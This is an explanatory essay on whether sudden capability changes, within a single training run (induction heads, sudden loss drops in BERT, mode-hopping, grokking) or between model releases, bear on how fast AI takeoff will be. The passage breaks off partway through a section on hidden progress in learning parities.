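# Sudden changes within AI training runs and jumps between model generations as evidence about takeoff

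## Training runs, model releases and what takeoff means

A neural network can acquire an ability abruptly in the middle of its training, and a newly released model can be much more capable than the one it replaces. Forecasters cite both kinds of change in arguments about whether takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, will be sudden. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as a sharp rise on a graph, but the graphs have different horizontal axes, and different people see them.

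### From a training step to a released model

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the function takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training usually starts from random weights. In one training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted it, works out for each weight which direction of change would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a little that way. In its simplest form:

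θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. A large run repeats this update many thousands of times over weeks or months. No single step moves the weights far, so an abrupt change in behaviour partway through needs an explanation.

The error has a name, the loss. For a language model it is the average, over N tokens of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

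L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. This model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Suppose an ability matters for only one token in 10,000, and the model's probability for those tokens jumps from 1% to 90%. The loss falls by ln 90 divided by 10,000, which is less than 0.0005 and too small to notice on the loss curve. Some changes are visible on the curve, and the best-known example is the formation of induction heads, small components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

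In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal by the time customers use them.

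During a run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can load each checkpoint as a working model, test it and compare it with the one before. If a team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and an ability is missing from one but present in the next, the change may have taken 900 steps or ten, and researchers cannot tell which from those two checkpoints alone.

The end of training and the public release are separate events, and a company may start using a model internally before either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview documents the sequence unusually clearly. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Before giving staff wide access, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff got an early version, which outsiders never saw,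 on February 24, 2026. The system card came out six weeks later, on April 7, and even then only a limited set of partners could use the model, for defensive cybersecurity. Most of the card's evaluations describe the final checkpoint rather than the version staff first used.

### Four horizontal axes

Anyone who plots AI progress has to choose what goes along the bottom of the graph. Four choices come up in the takeoff debate:

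- Training steps within one run. Every point is a checkpoint of the same network.
- Training compute across runs. Every point is a finished model, placed by the number of arithmetic operations that its training used, nearly always on a logarithmic scale.
- Release date. Every point is a finished model, placed on the day outsiders could first use it.
- Internal date. Every point is a model placed on the day it first existed inside the company.

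Most public charts use release dates. A typical example is *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI. It tracks the best score over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. This is a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress, rather than a single step up.

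Outsiders rarely get internal dates, but the charts in Kaplan's article end with three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on the market. OpenAI had published its own loss curve on November 22, which also ended with an unreleased model. So at the start of December 2026, a chart by internal date stood higher than a chart by release date for the same company.

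The compute axis also has a weakness, because algorithms improve. If a company finds a better training method and uses the same compute as last time, the new model sits directly above the old one, and the graph shows a jump in capability without any increase in compute. This is not rare. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, reported by 机器之心. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* addresses the problem by combining the trend over time with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

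An invented example shows how much the choice of axis matters. A company trains five models and gives each the same test. Compute is measured in multiples of the amount used to train the first model.

| Model | Training compute | Ready inside the company | Released | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | month 0 | month 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | month 6 | month 9 | 20 |
| C | 9 | month 12 | never | 30 |
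| D | 27 | month 18 | never | 40 |
| E | 81 | month 24 | month 27 | 50 |

The scores rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, gaining ten points for every tripling. They also rise in a straight line when plotted against internal date, gaining ten points every six months. Customers, however, see the best score on the market stay at 20 for eighteen months and then reach 50 in a day.

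Suppose the company also tracks one narrow skill, decoding a simple cipher, and that in each of the five runs accuracy rises from almost zero to almost perfect between steps 20,000 and 21,000 of 100,000. If a run lasts fifty days, that rise takes half a day. It is the fastest improvement in this history, but a plot of accuracy by release is flat because every model already had the skill when it reached customers.

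The size of a jump also depends on the vertical axis. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores and other measures are related to capability, but they can exaggerate or understate differences in it. If Lewis is right, "a big jump" always means a big jump on some particular measure. The point is hard to dispute, at least for benchmark percentages.

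### Takeoff speed and discontinuity

People use "fast" and "slow" takeoff loosely. The best-known attempt to define the terms uses economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in 2018, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces his wording. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one and so on.

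The word "before" matters because any year in which output doubles also ends a four-year stretch in which output at least doubled, barring a slump. The four-year doubling therefore counts only if it is over when the one-year doubling begins. If the world economy grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, takeoff was slow, because the first four years multiplied output by about 2.1. If growth instead stays at 3% for four years and output doubles in the fifth, takeoff was not slow.

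AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, looked for times when the world economy failed the general version of the test and found two apparent cases, both prehistoric or nearly so. In the clearer one, output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Estimates for that period are very rough, but a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would have almost no precedent in the economic record.

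A "slow" takeoff in this sense still involves rapid change. In the example above, the world takes only five years to go from fairly ordinary growth to doubling its output in a single year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale, and the mismatch has caused a fair amount of confusion.

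Discontinuity is a separate idea. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines it as an advance that pushes some metric well above the level expected from past progress, and measures its size in years of progress at the past rate. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can.) For example, the top rating on the list kept by the SSDF, a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

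The calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is short:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The subtraction matters for AI releases. In the invented history, model E beat model B by 30 points, which is a year and a half of progress at the earlier public rate of 20 points a year. E arrived a year and a half after B, so its discontinuity is zero. The customer saw a sudden jump only because the company had skipped two releases. If the company had managed to release E six months after B, the discontinuity would have been one year.

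Estimating the "past yearly rate" takes considerable judgment. AI Impacts' researchers decided case by case whether a trend was linear or exponential and where it began, and they generally switched to a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. They reported only discontinuities of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred "large". Chess in 2007 would not qualify. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts ten events in the history of technology that clearly departed from an established trend by more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers searched for abrupt cases, so these counts are not base rates. The ten-year threshold is also poorly suited to frontier AI. Language models have improved so quickly that a jump worth even two years of recent progress would be very large, but the threshold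 would exclude it.

Progress can be extremely fast and still be continuous, meaning that it never leaves its earlier path in a single step. A quantity that doubles every day on a steady exponential, for example, has no discontinuity. AI Impacts points out that when AI improves AI, each round of improvement might come only a little faster than the last, with no jump at any stage, and the whole process could still look much like a jump to the people living through it. A jump can also happen without the wider world speeding up, as when chess ratings leapt ahead in 2007.

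Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, modeled takeoff as a gradual feedback process in which AI does a growing share of AI research and so speeds up its own development. His *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson estimated about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, 25% less than one year and 10% less than three months, though he called the last figure especially shaky. The chance of a takeoff under three years falls to about 30% if it is measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead.

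The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that even smooth technical progress can fail Christiano's test if AI has little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output rises by about 12% in the first year and 83% in the second. The first one-year doubling begins early in that second year, long before any four-year doubling is complete, even though the AI sector grows at a constant rate throughout.

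The dispute over takeoff speed is commonly named after Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side to the economist Robin Hanson. Both men expect extremely rapid progress once AI is well past human ability, but they disagree about the period just before that. Christiano expects somewhat weaker systems to transform the economy first, so that the most powerful AI arrives in a world already changing very quickly. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay close to its usual path until some system crosses a threshold, even though its predecessors will have had similar designs and far less effect. He has said that he does not expect the four-year doubling to come first.

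## Induction heads and other sudden loss drops during training

A within-training transition is a change in a model's behaviour or internal workings that happens over a small share of one training run. The best-studied example in language models is the formation of induction heads, whose mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand.

### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 100%, and adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector in proportion to the shares. To set the shares, the head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each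 token it can attend to. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger its share.

An induction head uses this mechanism, together with a head in an earlier layer, to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, the model might see the sequence A B C A B, where each letter can stand for any token, and have to predict the sixth token.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. It attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so that each token now has a mark recording its predecessor:

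| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark | none | after A | after B | after C | after A |

The induction head computes its query from the current token, the B in fifth place, and its keys from the marks. Only the C in third place has the mark "after B", so nearly all the attention goes there. The head then copies C to the output, which raises the probability of C as the next token. If the text continues with C, the same procedure predicts A next.

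The rule works whatever the letters stand for, even for random tokens that never appeared together in the training data, which a memorised table of common word pairs could not handle. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to implement the rule, because in the first layer a token's key contains no information about the token before it.

### The transition in 34 models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks 34 transformers at Anthropic through training. The small ones had one to six layers, and some of these had only attention heads, without the MLPs (blocks that process each token's vector separately) that transformers normally have. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

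The researchers wanted to know how much each model benefited from having more text to go on, which they called in-context learning. They measured it with a simple score, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is negative when the model predicts better later in the text, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, the score's size was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 in a window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. In the small models the window came somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A size of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The researchers estimate that over 75% of the final in-context learning formed in the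 window, which for large models came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

Induction heads formed in the same window. To detect them, the team showed each model a random sequence twice and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. The loss curve also has a small bump in that window, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. It is the only such bump in the run.

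Changes in the models' predictions of single words fit the induction-head mechanism well. One test used the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" recurs. During the transition, the models became much better at completing the name when it was repeated. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

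Things that happen together can still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, never show the bump and never gain much in-context learning, but one-layer models could differ from deeper ones for many reasons. The team therefore built "smeared key" models, in which each token's key mixes in the key of the token before it:

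new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets the number s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The mixture supplies what the previous-token head would normally provide, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that changing when the heads can form, as this experiment does, tests whether their formation brings the ability about, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it.

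The team also removed heads from trained models more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed, but it is less certain that they produced most of the in-context learning, because it can also arise from interactions between heads and MLPs.

The researchers did not remove heads from the full-scale models, so the evidence for those models is a correlation across about 15 checkpoints per model. They also raise a plausible alternative, that the sudden change may occur when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and that induction heads are only one of several things this makes possible.

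Later work has narrowed the claim. *In-context learning* can also mean picking up a task from a few worked examples, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested how disabling different heads affects that ability. It depends mainly on function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, and these overlap little with induction heads. There is strong evidence that induction heads form abruptly, but it is much more doubtful that they explain most of what large models do with a prompt.

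### Why the parts arrive together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, traced the suddenness of the transition to parts that are of little use without one another. A one-number version of their toy model shows the effect. Three numbers a, b and c must multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

(1 − abc) × bc

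and changes b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. By the time they reach 0.5 the rate is about 0.22, some 22 times faster, because growth in each one steepens the slope for the other two. The loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops. If b and c sit at 1 from the beginning, a starts at a rate of 0.9 and slows as it approaches its goal, so the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

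Singh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a two-layer transformer. They showed it two handwritten characters, each with a random label, and trained it to label a third character that matched one of them. Accuracy stalled at 50%, the level expected from choosing at random between the two labels, and then jumped to 99.99%.

The researchers reran the training with chosen parts of the computation fixed in their finished state from the first step, which they call clamping. The loss fell smoothly when the model had only to learn to copy the label, and nearly smoothly when it had only to learn the matching. They concluded that the jump happens when the first layer's marks, the match and the copy all have to develop together. Experiments with different data were consistent with this explanation. More kinds of character delayed the matching, more labels delayed the copying, and either change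 delayed the whole transition.

They also found considerable redundancy among the induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect, yet the strongest head alone was enough for 98% accuracy. Experiments that remove one head at a time, as many of Olsson and colleagues' did, can therefore understate how much induction heads matter.

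Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found much the same three parts through a mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that sees N pairs of items and labels and must recall the label of one item. If the vectors have D entries, the model has 28D² weights, or 280,000 for D = 100. They proved that if every weight starts at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training moves the weights along only 19 directions, however large D is. In experiments, the weights moved far along only three of these directions, which correspond exactly to an induction head. When they prevented movement along the other 16, the head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

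With some further assumptions, they also proved the order in which the three quantities grow:

1. The output step comes first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, and that average contains a little of the right label, so copying it to the output already helps. This takes time proportional to N.
2. The match follows. Even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item on the label after it, and the second layer can begin to use the trace. This takes time proportional to N².
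3. The first layer's marks come last, and quickly, because the other two parts now make them very useful.

Doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form. The proof covers a toy task with idealised data, and the order may not carry over to natural text.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that attention patterns in small transformers begin to improve while the loss is still flat, before it suddenly drops. Grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, shows the same combination of gradual internal change and abrupt results.

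For real text, the timing is surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which induction heads begin to form:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 training steps. With 512 sequences, it gives about 407 million tokens but fewer than 800 steps. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing barely changed across three random seeds, which set the starting weights.

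In these experiments, induction heads formed in fewer steps when sequences were longer, the opposite of what happens in Muşat and colleagues' toy task. The two results are compatible because a longer stretch of real text gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step and more repeated word pairs, while a longer sequence in the toy task only adds wrong answers to choose from.

The timing of other transitions is harder to predict. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used an artificial task in which the model had to discover which few inputs mattered for each output. The loss fell in separate drops, each of which coincided with the model learning the pattern for one output. Changing the random seed changed the order and timing of the drops.

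### Sudden grammar in a masked language model

Chen and colleagues found a second drop that is clearly visible in total loss. It occurs in BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Some attention heads in such models learn to connect grammatically related words. For example, when the model has to guess "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

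Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT models from three random seeds and saw the loss fall steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 each time. The drop has two stages. First, the grammatical attention pattern appears within a brief window. Shortly afterwards, while the loss is still falling, scores begin to climb on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair. Both stages remained abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures instead of accuracy, so the abruptness did not come from pass-or-fail scoring.

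To test for cause, the team added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. The team trained each model further on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Lower loss is better. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
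|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar, but the table supports a weaker claim, because a model without the pattern evidently learned other ways to handle much of the grammar. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, and this model still had about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. The researchers acknowledge that models eventually learn such alternatives for some abilities.

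The pattern also competes with an alternative strategy. When the team suppressed the pattern, the model adopted that strategy instead, and the loss showed a different sudden drop at around step 6,000. Brief suppression early in training helped a little, though the benefit faded with longer training. Lifting the suppression while the model was midway through adopting the alternative strategy produced the worst models. A run may therefore be unusually easy to damage during a transition, at least in a model of this kind.

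### Transitions under a smooth loss curve

Most changes do not show up in the total loss. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual pieces of text can suddenly fall or rise while the average over the whole corpus falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such breakthroughs occur often throughout training. Their method, POLCA, splits changes in the loss by the direction in which the weights are moving and groups examples that improve together. In tests on arithmetic and English, the groups often corresponded to a recognisable skill.

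The largest study of this kind is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. It covers more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The researchers followed the loss on single tokens, each in its own context, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

loss at time t ≈ final level + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

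Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, τ is the moment at the centre of the drop, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its steepness. A typical token's loss held steady at a high value, fell over a short period and then levelled off at a lower value. The loss on a given token usually fell at about the same time in independent runs.

Loss fell early on many tokens and later on progressively fewer, so the average of all these steps was a smooth curve. The spread of the learning times alone was enough to reconstruct almost the exact shape of the total loss curve. Giving more weight to text that the model was about to learn made the loss fall 11% faster.

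A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence that no single change dominates the average loss at that point in training, but poor evidence that each skill is improving gradually.

Internal measurements can also reveal abrupt changes. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracked how vectors move through a model's deeper layers and sorted that movement into two regimes. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of vectors in one regime rose from almost zero to the vast majority. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden shift from letter fragments to real words that did not appear in the loss curve, though the study used only one tiny model trained on a small amount of Shakespeare.

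Much learning is gradual, however. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models' internal representation of numbers develops smoothly from the start of pretraining, even though similar structures appear abruptly in small networks that learn only arithmetic. This difference is probably because ordinary text keeps supplying new examples of numbers in use, while the small networks first memorise a fixed set.

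Some apparent jumps are artefacts of measurement. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) saw sharp jumps in a measure of how strongly a model preferred the right word over a near-synonym. They traced the jumps to the softmax, the final calculation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. In the cases they analysed, the underlying geometry could not have moved.

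### Mode-hopping

In most of the transitions described so far, a model acquires something and keeps it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found abrupt changes that reverse. They used problems with a tempting shortcut to test checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, open models whose developers publish their checkpoints and training data.

One test gives a model 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved problem whose answer breaks the sequence. A shorter version with three solved problems would be "8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, 68 − 60 = ?" A model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

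Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. It also appeared in other tests, such as puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer and statements that sound false but are true. In one test, the model had to work out whom it was supposed to be from scattered biographical facts. From 2 trillion tokens on, it named the person correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about the person's life swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Pretraining loss and scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

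The team ruled out several kinds of noise as the cause of the swings. The swings remained when the team measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. One more training step barely changed the results, so the swings did not come from step-to-step jitter. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

The researchers' explanation is that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data determine which one prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training on data from stretches of the original run in which the model had favoured the arithmetic, and it kept using the arithmetic. Data from stretches that had favoured the shortcut kept it using the shortcut, and with randomly chosen data it continued to switch between the two. This supports the claim about recent data,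 though the experiment covered only one test and one model.

The model still did well on ordinary maths questions, where no shortcut competes with the right method, so a score of 0% here doesn't mean that it had forgotten how to subtract. The hops are also fairly specific to each dataset. Two collections of film reviews tested almost the same skill, but the model's results on them across checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.43. Larger models hopped more consistently across datasets and used the general method more often, but they still hopped on harder problems.

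The state of a checkpoint can still affect the finished model. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint that did consistently well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, with one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier one also scored higher on robustness to attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer (53% versus 21%). Because these checkpoints were chosen for their contrasting test results, two picked at random would probably differ less.

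### How much each transition covers

These transitions differ enormously in breadth, even though all of them can look like a cliff on a suitably chosen graph.

| Transition | Place and width in the run | Effect on total loss | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | 2.5–5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large run | Small visible bump | Use of earlier text in general |
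| Grammatical attention (Chen and colleagues) | Steps 20,000–30,000 of a planned 1 million | Steep drop | Grammar and many language tasks |
| One token in context (Wang and colleagues) | A short stretch at almost any point | None visible | One prediction |
| Mode-hopping (Wen and colleagues) | Within 20 billion tokens, repeatedly over trillions | None visible | Shortcut or general method on one type of problem |

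Each of these changes is brief. The drop in BERT takes up 1% of the planned run. A change lasting 20 billion tokens takes up about 0.4% of a 5-trillion-token run, and one lasting 2.5 billion tokens would take up 0.05%.

The effects on loss differ much more. Induction heads widened the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens by at least 0.25 on every kind of text. The rare ability in the earlier example, which mattered for one token in 10,000, changed the average loss by less than 1/500 as much.

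In these language models, the two transitions broad enough to show in total loss both came within the first few percent of training. A model that has just formed induction heads is still very weak, and a two-layer network goes through the same change as one with 13 billion parameters. Researchers have found abrupt changes later in long runs, but these are narrower, and some had reversed by the next checkpoint, 20 billion tokens later.

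## Grokking: sudden test accuracy after gradual internal change

Grokking is the best-known abrupt change late in training. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on unseen examples of the same task. Much later, its accuracy on them climbs to nearly 100%. The essay *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* cites grokking as evidence that the ability to generalise arrives in sudden jumps, so that a small extra input could push AI past the threshold for takeoff.

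### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. Their most famous run used division modulo 97, which is division on a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 on this clock.

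There are 9,312 such equations. The researchers trained the network on a random half of them and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 49 comes after 48.

The network answered almost all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all the unseen equations right. The loss on unseen equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which most engineers would have called overfitting and taken as a reason to stop the run.

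The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of the table that the network trained on. At shares of around 25–30%, removing one more percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

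### How the network learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokked network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned to represent each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and to add numbers by adding their angles.

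To do this, it first converts each input into a sine and a cosine at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. It then combines them with the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

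The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat the closest wrong ones by only a tiny margin. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, while at k = 35 it scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

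The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten internal directions that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### Gradual progress under the plateau

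Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and look for it. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the abrupt change in behaviour:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers that it had previously memorised.

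The two measures split the run into three phases. Each training step was a full pass through the training data.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary training and test losses barely change during circuit formation, even though most of the circuit forms then, so anyone watching only those losses would think nothing was happening. Test loss stays high because the memorised material is still there and interferes with answers to unseen pairs. It drops when the network removes that material.

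Weight decay probably drives both later phases. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step (by 0.1% in this run) unless the gradient counteracts this. The trigonometric circuit gives the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this account, in which a memorising and a generalising circuit compete, has led to successful predictions. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on a much smaller set of examples.

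Nanda and colleagues' measures are seriously limited because computing them requires knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers found by reverse-engineering the finished network. The researchers also could not predict when the drop would come. Other groups have since proposed detectors that do not require the finished circuit, including a gradient-based measure in Wang's *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026).

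### Hidden progress in learning parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that a network made gradual progress while its performance curve stayed flat, on a task where gradual progress seems almost impossible. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k matter. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible trios, and a wrong trio gives no hint even if two of its three positions are right, because its product matches the correct answer exactly half the time.

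Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. The main experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. The curves look like blind search that eventually gets lucky, but Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject that explanation:

- Blind search is most likely to succeed on its first try and less likely on each later one. In a million runs, no network succeeded especially early.
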